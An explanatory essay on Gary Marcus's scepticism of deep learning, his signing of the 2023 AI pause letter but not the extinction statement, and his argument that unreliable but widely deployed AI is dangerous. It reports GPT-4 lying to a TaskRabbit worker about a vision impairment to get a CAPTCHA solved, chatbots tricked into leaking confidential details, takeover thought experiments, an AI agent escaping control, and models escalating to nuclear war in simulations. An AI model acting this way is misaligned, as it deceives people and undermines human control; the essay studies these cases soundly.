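# Gary Marcus, the 2023 AI pause letter and his dispute with the extinction warning

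## Who Gary Marcus is and what the two documents said

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist who has argued for years that deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, is less capable and less trustworthy than its promoters believe. In March 2023 he signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He did not sign a one-sentence appeal published two months later (the extinction statement), which said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

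### Marcus and his case against deep learning

Marcus came to AI from the study of the human mind. He is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, where he also directed a centre for research on how infants learn language, according to *Gary Marcus*, his profile page at Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI). *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian* (Joyner, 2017) reports that Uber bought his AI start-up, Geometric Intelligence, in 2016 and that he launched Uber's AI laboratory. In 2019 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *Rebooting AI*, a book for general readers about what they thought the field was missing.

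Deep learning trains a neural network, a web of simple mathematical units joined by connections of varying strength. To train a network to recognise turtles, engineers give it many labelled pictures rather than a description of what a turtle looks like. After each guess, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths in whatever direction would have made the guess better. After enough of these corrections, the network labels new pictures well. What it has learned about turtles is stored in the connection strengths, which are numbers that nobody can easily interpret.

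A large language model is a neural network trained in this way on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given half a sentence, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, was the pause letter's benchmark.

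In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), Marcus already described deep learning as a technique for statistical analysis, and much of his case follows from that description. He thinks statistics about data do not amount to knowledge of the world. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he gave the example of ripples in a stream that look like a car. A person dismisses the resemblance because they know that cars do not float. This judgement takes both perception and general knowledge, and in his view current systems had only perception. They lack common sense, which Marcus and Davis illustrate in *AI's hardest problem?* with facts too dull for anyone to bother stating, such as that people don't like losing money, and that you can keep money in a wallet and the wallet in a pocket.

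If that diagnosis is right, such systems will be unreliable, doing well on cases that resemble their training data but sometimes failing without warning on others. *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense*, a magazine feature that ran in Brandknew, reported that changing a few inputs could make an image-recognition system label a turtle as a gun. Marcus also concludes that bigger networks and more data will not by themselves produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, let alone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost all of that work. According to McLaughlin's (2019) summary of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis wanted researchers to give machines concepts of time, space and causality.

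The book's diagnosis has held up better than some of its examples. In Prometheus Root's later review, *Rebooting AI*, the reviewer cited ChatGPT's handling of language and concluded that the book's factual claims were partly out of date but its deeper argument was unresolved. The reviewer also complained that the book's proposed solution describes a goal without explaining how to reach it, which seems fair. Listing what machines lack also doesn't show that deep learning can never provide it.

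### What he said about machine takeover before ChatGPT

Marcus thinks AI is weak, but in 2013 he did not dismiss the idea of it taking over. That October he wrote *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, for the New Yorker's website. The Oxford Martin School also carries the essay. Barrat, borrowing from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, argued that any sufficiently intelligent goal-driven system may come to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach whatever goal it has, so even a chess robot might want to build a spaceship if it were smart enough.

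Marcus called this step glib, because IBM's Deep Blue played superb chess and had never shown any interest in acquiring anything. But he warned that once computers can reprogram and improve themselves, their goals could change, and the risk of their outwitting people in a struggle over resources "cannot simply be dismissed". The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI in less than two decades. Marcus thought it would take at least twice as long, but still thought it likely that machines would surpass people at just about everything before the end of the century. He also repeated, without disputing it, the mathematician Vernor Vinge's warning that a ban on superintelligent computers would only ensure that somebody else built them. That is slightly at odds with his signing the pause letter ten years later, though a six-month pause is far more limited than a ban.

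He expressed the same doubt and concern in interviews from around that time. In PBS's *In conversation with Gary Marcus on robots and Spike Jonze's 'Her'*, he was asked whether people should fear robots. He replied that the stories might be fanciful but that nobody had a proof, and that work on keeping machines safe should start sooner rather than later. He was blunter in a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, excerpted by the blog Afflictor, saying, "I actually think we should be worried."

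Marcus soon added a second worry. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, an essay for the Wall Street Journal, Marcus (2014) granted that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had a point about the survival of the species but put that danger many decades away. Meanwhile, he observed, people were already handing a great deal of power and control to automated systems, a danger that does not depend on superintelligence.

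By the time of *Rebooting AI*, the second worry had almost replaced the first. Marcus and Davis wrote that their biggest fear was that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", not that machines would obliterate people. They joked that anyone attacked by a robot should close the door and, if necessary, lock it, and Marcus repeated the joke in a talk for Big Think. Their serious reassurance was that a machine with real common sense could also understand a general instruction, such as one not to injure a human being.

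Marcus gave the fullest version of that argument in another Big Think talk, which introduces him as the author of *Rebooting AI*. He was responding to a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system rewarded for making paper clips runs out of metal and starts taking the small amount in human bodies. Marcus replied that no existing machine was anywhere near so resourceful. He also argued that the story needs a machine that is both brilliant and stupid, because anything able to hunt people down for their metal would need a rich understanding of the world, and therefore a lot of common sense. He thought a basic rule against harming humans, of the kind Isaac Asimov imagined in his 1940s fiction, would prevent the scenario. Finally, he pointed to the board game Go, which is about capturing territory. Machines could not play it in 1970 and had since beaten the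 best human player, but they still had no desire for actual territory.

Marcus's argument is weakest where it assumes that a machine that understands people will care about them. A machine could know that people object to being turned into paper clips and have no goal that makes the objection matter. Marcus's own 2013 essay had quoted Bostrom making this point, that a superintelligence that values nothing except calculating the digits of pi is no less possible than one that values human welfare, and probably easier to build. Marcus did allow for the problem in the talk, where he asked for "some basic values in the machines" and a little legislation as well as common sense. But that is reassuring only if engineers put the values in before any machine becomes resourceful enough to be dangerous. Marcus predicted that they would, but gave little reason to believe it.

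Marcus's earlier statements agree only in part. In all of them he put superintelligence a long way off. From 2014 on he also saw a nearer danger in automated systems with more power than judgement. In the Big Think talk he compared such systems to a not very bright person in the White House and said nobody should trust them with decisions about hiring or jail sentences. The statements conflict over what would happen if far more capable machines did arrive. In his 2013 essay he argued that a chess computer's indifference was no reason to relax, but in the talk he gave the indifference of Go programs as one reason to call takeover a science fiction fantasy. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been correcting different audiences, since the essay addressed readers who found the fear silly and the talk addressed people he thought were "scared about the wrong things". In either case, nobody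 could have predicted from these statements how he would answer a public warning about extinction.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, describes as a Pennsylvania nonprofit that Musk funds and advises. The letter is dated 22 March 2023. When the press covered it a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The official text, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), now shows 31,810 signatures. Its central request is that every AI lab spend at least six months without training any system stronger than GPT-4. A longer list of proposals for safety rules and regulation follows.

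The letter gives a mixture of reasons for a pause. It asks whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether they should automate away all the jobs. It also asks about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and about losing control of civilisation. People worried about fake news could therefore sign it alongside people worried about superintelligence. The letter mentions "potentially catastrophic effects on society" but never uses the word "extinction".

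The extinction statement is a single sentence, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It says, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request to any company or government. The preamble to Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the statement is brief because the organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to make it common knowledge how many experts took them seriously. Signing therefore meant being counted among those experts. In Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, did mention misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the statement itself does not mention them.

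Eleven well-known figures divided as follows.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning pioneer, University of Montreal | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Co-author of the standard AI textbook, Berkeley | Signed | Signed |
| Max Tegmark | MIT physicist, president of the Future of Life Institute | Signed | Signed |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist, New York University | Signed | Did not sign |
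| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning pioneer, University of Toronto | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Deep learning pioneer, chief AI scientist at Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethics researcher | Did not sign | Did not sign |
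| Emily Bender | Linguist and critic of large language models | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The signatures are easy to confirm. All six names in the last column are on the Center for AI Safety's own list, at or near the top or well within it, and an early copy of the pause letter's list, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), has Bengio, Russell, Musk, Tegmark and Marcus among its first 26 names. Absences are harder to prove, and the evidence for them varies. Marcus, LeCun, Musk, Gebru and Bender are not among the hundreds of names that the Center for AI Safety displays under the extinction statement. LeCun also objected to the pause letter in a tweet he later deleted, which IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* preserved: "I disagree with its premise." Hassabis, Hinton, Gebru and Bender are not among the more than 230 leading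 names in the early copy of the pause letter's list. The letter's first footnote cites a paper by Gebru and Bender on the dangers of large language models, but Bender publicly attacked the letter within a day of its appearance in the press, as ForkLog (2023) recorded.

Fear of AI alone does not explain who signed which document. Altman, whose company had the most to lose from a halt, signed the extinction warning. He had declined to sign the pause letter because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) found that objection odd, since the statement he had just signed was only 22 words long. Marcus supported the pause letter, which would have stopped work at the leading laboratories, because he was concerned about misinformation, according to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information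 apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023). He did not sign the extinction warning, though it would not have halted any work. Someone who wants the largest AI systems halted might be expected to agree that preventing the worst thing they could do should be a priority. Were his two decisions consistent, and did he have good reasons for them?

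## What signing the pause letter meant

The first half of the pause letter contains its arguments, and the second half contains its requests for action. Marcus had doubts about the first half but agreed with much of the second, so his signature is hard to interpret without considering the two separately.

### The argument and the demands

The letter starts from the premise that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. The Future of Life Institute supports this with a footnote listing twelve works from rival camps. The list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. It also includes a study of how language models might affect jobs and the critical paper by Gebru and Bender.

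The letter also describes the companies as locked in "an out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody, including the builders, can understand, predict or reliably control. A reader can agree that there is a race without agreeing that the companies are building minds. Even Bender agreed that there was an out-of-control race, according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, but she disputed the letter's description of what the labs were building.

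The letter adds that current systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The four questions that follow range from propaganda to the loss of control of civilisation. Because these are questions, the letter gives no date or probability for any of these outcomes. Still, asking whether to build minds that could replace humanity implies a belief that building them is at least possible.

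The letter answers mostly by saying that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. It also says developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that they need more confidence when the possible effects are larger. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the letter replies, "That point is now."

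The demands follow:

- The six-month halt should be public and verifiable and should include all the key actors.
- If the labs don't do this quickly, governments should step in and impose a moratorium.
- Labs and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them. Any system that follows the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".
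- Researchers should concentrate on making today's systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, among other things.
- Developers should help policymakers set up new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic media, auditing, liability for harm, public funding of safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

The letter called for a narrower halt than much of the commentary suggested. It says it does not mean a pause on AI development in general, and Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) add that products already on the market could stay there. But the halt was also more open-ended than it looked, because the letter has no rule for ending it, and a standard of safety beyond reasonable doubt could have kept it going for years. The institute conceded in the same FAQs that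 the full programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Most of these demands have nothing to do with digital minds. Someone who thinks a large language model is a glorified autocomplete can still want watermarks, audits and legal liability. The six-month halt is harder to separate from the letter's argument, because it applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 itself could still spread to new users and products. That limit makes obvious sense if danger grows with capability, but less sense if, as Marcus thought, the problem is that systems like GPT-4 are already unreliable.

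### What Marcus said he was endorsing

A month before the letter appeared, Marcus had proposed a different pause, on large-scale deployment rather than research. He wrote *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?* with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament and former cabinet minister. They were reacting to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which had talked of harming and blackmailing users and had tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to end his marriage. Marcus and Rempel Garner considered three policies. Governments could leave the companies alone, which the two thought foolhardy after the experience of social media. Governments could also shut down AI research, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had urged because he thought AI threatened human survival, but Marcus and Rempel Garner thought this would throw away possible advances in science and medicine. They chose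 the third policy, which was to allow research under rules but pause large-scale deployment, such as the sudden release of an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, until there was a framework for making it safe. They modeled this on drug regulation, in which a company starts with small trials and moves to larger ones only when the evidence supports it.

That is nearly the opposite of the pause letter, which would have stopped the training and left the deployment alone. The two policies overlap, since no company can release a model it hasn't trained, but the letter's pause would have done nothing about the chatbots that prompted the essay.

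Marcus signed the letter despite reservations. In a newsletter post on the day it became public, he wrote that he "had no hand in drafting it" and that there were "things to fuss over". As an example, he questioned the letter's threshold, asking what would count as more powerful than GPT-4 and how anyone would know, when OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training data. He supported the letter's "spirit", which he took to be that people should proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits.

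His question about the threshold was a good one. Margaret Mitchell, a fierce critic of the letter who wrote the paper with Bender and Gebru, made the same complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute answered that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some fixed amount. That would work as a rule for the future, but setting the amount at GPT-4's level would have required OpenAI to reveal more than it had. Altman told the Senate that May that computation was the easiest measure, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent.

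Signing the letter brought Marcus his most viewed tweet, with more than five million views, and "an immense amount of pushback". He replied to the critics at length in *The Open Letter Controversy*.

Marcus first addressed the letter's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute. He argued that people should judge the letter by what it says, not by who wrote it or by Musk's involvement. Most signers had nothing to do with the institute, he said, and the real news was that people who were not natural allies had come together, such as Bengio and himself, who had held a heated public debate in 2019. But Bengio was a poor example of an outsider, because the institute's FAQs list him and Russell among the experts its staff consulted while composing the letter. By Marcus's own principle, the letter's reference to "digital minds" also counts, and he could not attribute it to the sponsor.

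Next he complained that most critics offered no alternative, and he called doing nothing "truly the most foolish option". The complaint was no doubt fair to some of the people who attacked the letter on social media, but the letter's best critics had proposals of their own.

Marcus described the letter's scope more accurately. He said it proposed a brief pause on "one very specific project" with known risks and no known solutions, and noted that it asked for more research of other kinds. The letter did not ask for a ban on AI or GPT-4, or for a permanent ban on anything. His description omits the words "at least" and the fallback of a government moratorium, but it is closer to the text than the idea that the signers wanted to stop AI.

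Marcus wrote that many signers were "worried at least as much about short-term risk" as about the long term, and this point about motive matters most for his later refusal. He still thought large language models were unreliable and not close to AGI, but he believed they could "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were releasing them so fast with so little regulation. He calls this danger, which doesn't require superintelligence, mediocre AI risk.

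Marcus returned to his February position when he testified beside Altman on 16 May 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records Senator John Kennedy asking the witnesses for two or three specific rules they would impose if they were in charge. Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public money for research into more trustworthy AI, rather than just bigger AI. He did not include a halt to training in his answer. He told another senator that, before getting a licence, a developer should have to show outside scientists why a product's benefits outweigh its harms.

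The letter's pause would at least have delayed the next generation of models and given regulators some time, which Marcus wanted, and it was the proposal available at the time. That seems to be what he meant when he said he supported the letter's spirit.

### Why other people signed

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to check Marcus's claim about the other signers' motives. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They asked each for a half-hour interview and had written questions for those without the time. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They wrote the paper for a university course and it was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved the passages about them.

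Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Most of them also didn't foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and a prominent early signatory, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

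These signatories had signed mainly to get attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, since a lab that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Others were addressing regulators, and many wanted the public to notice. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. He also complained that releasing products nobody understands is "just bad engineering". The signatories all believed AI development was going too fast, for reasons ranging from convincing falsehoods and better phishing emails to lost jobs, weapons and the concentration of power in a few companies.

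A few signatories did fear human extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher who, like Vardi, signed the letter, argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. He thought nothing stronger than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

The study can't show what proportion of signatories resembled Vardi. About three quarters of the people the students emailed contributed nothing, and those who did may have been the ones with reservations to explain. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism had given signatories a reason to distance themselves from the letter's more dramatic passages. Struckman and Kupiec admit to "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". But Marcus only needed it to be true that some people had signed without fearing superintelligence, and the study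 has more than enough clear cases to show that.

### The hype objection

Marcus's opponents could accept all of this and still think he should not have signed, because they objected to the letter's message to the public, whatever its signatories privately believed.

Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who co-wrote the paper cited in the letter's first footnote, issued a joint reply two days after the letter made the news. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, because the letter steered the discussion towards imaginary powerful minds. They attributed the harms to what people and corporations do with automated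 systems. DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls for regulators to focus instead on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

They were not surprised that the Future of Life Institute would publish such a letter, because they regarded the institute as a longtermist organisation, one that gives great weight to the far future and, in their description, hopes that enhanced "posthumans" will colonise space. But Axbom (2023), in *I also urge you to read this just-published message*, quotes them as "dismayed to see the number of computing professionals" who had signed it, including Marcus.

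In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought the letter focused on a speculative version of each. The letter's question about work was whether to automate away all the jobs. They thought AI was more likely to shift power from workers to companies, some of which had already used artists' pictures without paying for them. The safety question was about losing control of civilisation, but they pointed out that people had already tricked almost every released chatbot into leaking confidential details, and that a hacked AI assistant could soon do more harm. They called the letter "criti-hype", or criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticises, because it relied on OpenAI's own report,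 which emphasised GPT-4's performance in human examinations. They argued that a model can pass a bar exam without being much use as a lawyer.

Marcus conceded part of this objection. In his follow-up post he acknowledged "legitimate concerns about the hypey-ness" of the letter, but denied that they weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were releasing at unprecedented scale. It would have been strange for him to dismiss those concerns, since he had spent a decade accusing others of overselling deep learning. The complaint about hype was reasonable for GPT-4, but later systems have made "human-competitive" a much less extravagant description.

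Marcus did disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton authors, about misinformation, but the disagreement had nothing to do with AGI. Marcus feared deliberate campaigns and told Marketplace that he expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 American election a "train wreck". Kapoor and Narayanan thought that propaganda was harder to distribute than to write. They argued that freely available models had been good enough to write it for some time, without any prominent case of their use. They worried more about people trusting a machine that makes plausible mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Marcus makes similar criticisms, and all three agreed that these systems were unreliable.

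AI Snake Oil also criticized the pause itself. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that containment might work for nuclear weapons or human cloning, but language models are far cheaper to build, the knowledge is widespread, and a compressed version of a model from Meta could already run on a 2020 laptop. They added that halting new training would do nothing about harms from models already in use. They preferred to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection law. Their laptop example shows that existing capabilities could not be withdrawn, but it doesn't rule out delaying the next and largest models, which only a few companies could train in 2023. Their point about existing harms is stronger, and it counts more against Marcus than against most signatories because he was worried about existing systems.

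Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist in the MIT study, thought someone could sign a text and disown the way it frames the issue. Nobody agrees with everything in such a document, he said, so "you weigh it up", and on average the letter matched his beliefs. The Future of Life Institute took the same view after publication. It told people who thought AGI was hype "That's OK", and wrote that not all the signatories agreed with it completely. This seems right as far as belief goes. Marcus stated his reservations on the day and repeated them within the week, so readers of his posts could tell that he did not expect digital minds to take over.

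Most people, however, didn't read his posts. They read that more than a thousand experts had signed a frightening letter, and its effect depended on readers taking the signatures as agreement. Vardi signed despite rejecting almost every line, and if a signature is compatible with that, the public can learn very little from it about what experts think. One reader commented under Marcus's follow-up post that the nuance of his position had been lost because of his association with the institute. In 2026, Marcus himself counted the letter among the publicity successes of the people he calls "Doomers". His name had helped spread the letter's framing, even though he could disown it as a statement of his own opinion.

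A later letter was easier to sign but made a much weaker demand. In July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, as saying that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the letter's success partly to wording that let people support preparations without endorsing "a particular view of the risks we face". The 2023 organisers had asked for something definite that would require sacrifice, and had included claims that many of their own supporters didn't believe.

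### What came of the pause

No pause took place in 2023, and no government imposed one. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted that nobody had yet implemented the moratorium when the extinction statement appeared at the end of May, two months into the proposed six-month pause.

The letter got the attention that many signatories had wanted. Within days the institute pointed out that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used it to press governments to adopt ethical rules for AI. It is less clear whether the letter changed anything inside the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed, told the MIT students that he thought the labs had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know.

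In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI made both decisions alone and only for its own models, and each pause lasted two weeks or less, whereas the pause letter had asked every leading lab to stop together for at least six months.

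## Why AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent

On the day the pause letter became public, Marcus explained in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* why he was so worried about systems he didn't consider very intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton had just told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Marcus had passed the warning on to his Twitter followers. People who knew him as a sceptic wondered whether he had changed his mind, but he hadn't. He still called large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he didn't expect computers to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. In the near term he feared mediocre AI risk, which comes from AI that is unreliable but widely deployed, both in the number of people using it and in its access to the rest of the world.

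### The argument and its premises

Marcus did not set his argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. How much harm someone or something can do depends more on power, and especially on access, than on intelligence.
2. Large language models are unreliable.
3. Companies are giving them to huge numbers of people and connecting them to other software.
4. Criminals and terrorists have noticed them and can use them.
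5. Nobody has much control over them.
6. So people should take precautions now, whether or not AGI is near.

To support the claim about power, Marcus gave the example of "a single idiot with the nuclear codes", who could destroy the world with only modest intelligence. He is right that great harm doesn't require great intelligence. A commenter on his follow-up post cited the Morris worm, an unremarkable program that spread across the internet in 1988 and damaged many systems. But power and intelligence are less separate than Marcus's example suggests. Idiots rarely get the nuclear codes because governments take care not to give them out, and intelligence is one way to get access that nobody meant to give, as hackers and con artists do.

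Marcus's next example is a test described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Marcus concluded that such a model could create "all kinds of mayhem" in the hands of a bad actor. That is a lot to conclude from one test, and the model had help, since the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, had a researcher do its web browsing. Still, a program that can only write text can affect the world if it can persuade a person to act for it.

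On crime, Marcus relied on a report that Europol, the European Union's police agency, had published the day before. Europol warned that language models would let fraudsters write phishing messages faster, more convincingly and on a much larger scale, and imitate particular people's style. It also warned that terrorists could use ChatGPT to gather information on subjects such as financing and anonymous file sharing. The fraud warning is stronger, because search engines already help people gather information. Large frauds of a related kind followed. heise online's *AI as a black swan*, summarising a later article by Marcus, mentions an employee in Hong Kong who sent fraudsters 25 million US dollars after watching a deepfake video.

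Unreliability matters less to criminals than to most other users. A company that puts a chatbot in charge of hiring needs it to be right nearly every time, but a fraudster who sends a million emails can profit even if nearly all of them fail. Marcus's argument therefore applies to both accidents and misuse. More reliable models would cause fewer accidents, but they would also be more useful to criminals.

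The premise about access has held up best. In March 2023 Marcus had to point to a start-up, Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other people's software. Three years later the leading companies were all building agents, AI systems that use such software to carry out long tasks by themselves.

The conclusion is harder to assess, because Marcus gave no probability. He had suggested 1% on Twitter, but called it a thought experiment and said only that the true number was "not 0%". Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, wanted him to rank AI against other dangers. Marcus thought this a distraction, since car accidents kill fewer people than cancer and nobody takes that as a reason to drop seatbelt laws. But seatbelt laws are a small burden, and the size of a risk matters more when the precaution is a large one. *p(doom)*, an essay Marcus wrote later in 2023,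 quotes a graduate student, Aryeh Englander, making much the same point, that people who think disaster more likely will accept larger sacrifices to prevent it. A risk above zero is enough to justify audits, but Marcus needed to say more about the odds to justify halting the largest training runs.

### From a power cut to a war

The March essay moves from propaganda and terrorism to nuclear war in a single sentence. Marcus's later essay describes one way this could happen. In his scenario, criminals short the stock market, betting that prices will fall, and then use AI to shut down the US power grid and internet to cause the fall. The US wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict grows into a full physical war.

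| Step | What AI could supply | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals bet that share prices will fall | Very little | Choose the crime |
| They shut down the grid and the internet | Help with phishing and malicious code | Leave the systems poorly defended |
| The US blames Russia | Forged or misleading evidence | Misread the evidence and trust the result |
| The two countries go to war | Bad military advice, if commanders ask for it | Retaliate, and fail to stop |

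Fake images may be enough to move the market a little, without an attack. In May 2023, fake AI-made pictures of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the Russian state outlet RT shared them. American share prices fell, then mostly recovered within minutes as people realised the pictures were fake, according to Daily Kos' *Guess what happened to stock market due to AI images on Twitter*.

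Shutting down a national grid is far more difficult, but it might happen without criminals. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a government that had already broken into another country's food and water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. The experts Axios consulted tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. This scenario fits Marcus's argument better than his own story does, because it requires only access to such systems and poor control of the AI.

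The mistake about Russia is plausible too. *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025) describes a war game by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in which a cyberattack with no obvious culprit cripples American infrastructure and kills dozens of people. The game's designers chose that problem, so the game isn't evidence of how often it would arise. For Marcus's scenario to happen, American officials would also have to settle on the wrong country and be sure enough to attack it.

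People can also stop a machine's error from causing a disaster. In 1983 an ordinary Soviet computer system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). The need for such human checks is a reason to be alarmed by another of Marcus's examples, the use of language models to run military strategy. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, command in fictional crises resembling Ukraine and Taiwan. Almost all of them preferred to escalate, some as far as nuclear weapons. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she said, referring to the Cold War general known for his enthusiasm for bombing (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Are We Waking Up Fast Enough to the Dangers of AI Militarism?*, 2025).

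Those models are now old. Kenneth Payne tested newer ones in simulated nuclear crises in 2026. His simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and all-out nuclear war happened about twice as often through these accidents as by a model's decision, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The ratio depends partly on how he set up the game, so it is weak evidence about real crises.

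AI could considerably raise the risk of war in Marcus's scenario just by making attacks cheaper and more frequent, without changing anything that happens afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one serious attack in ten causes a long blackout, Washington blames the wrong country for one in ten of those blackouts, it responds to one in ten of those mistakes with force, and one in ten of those clashes becomes a major war. Then one serious attack in 10,000 leads to a major war, and a thousand independent attacks would bring a nearly 10% chance of at least one. Nobody knows the true figures, and real attacks aren't independent, since defenders learn from them.

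### Misinformation and elections

Marcus's most confident forecast was about elections. In Calcalist's *This is the teenage phase of AI* (2023), he said that Russia had spent about $1 million a month on disinformation around the 2016 American election, and that AI would cut the cost to almost nothing while improving the quality. He thought most people would end up despairing or believing whatever they liked.

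Marcus had a good example of chatbots getting facts wrong. ChatGPT had output a false claim that a law professor, Jonathan Turley, sexually harassed a student on a trip to Alaska. The trip never took place, and the Washington Post article ChatGPT cited did not exist. Microsoft's Bing then repeated the claim, citing the column in which Turley had denied it. But nobody intended this falsehood, so we can learn little from it about organised propaganda.

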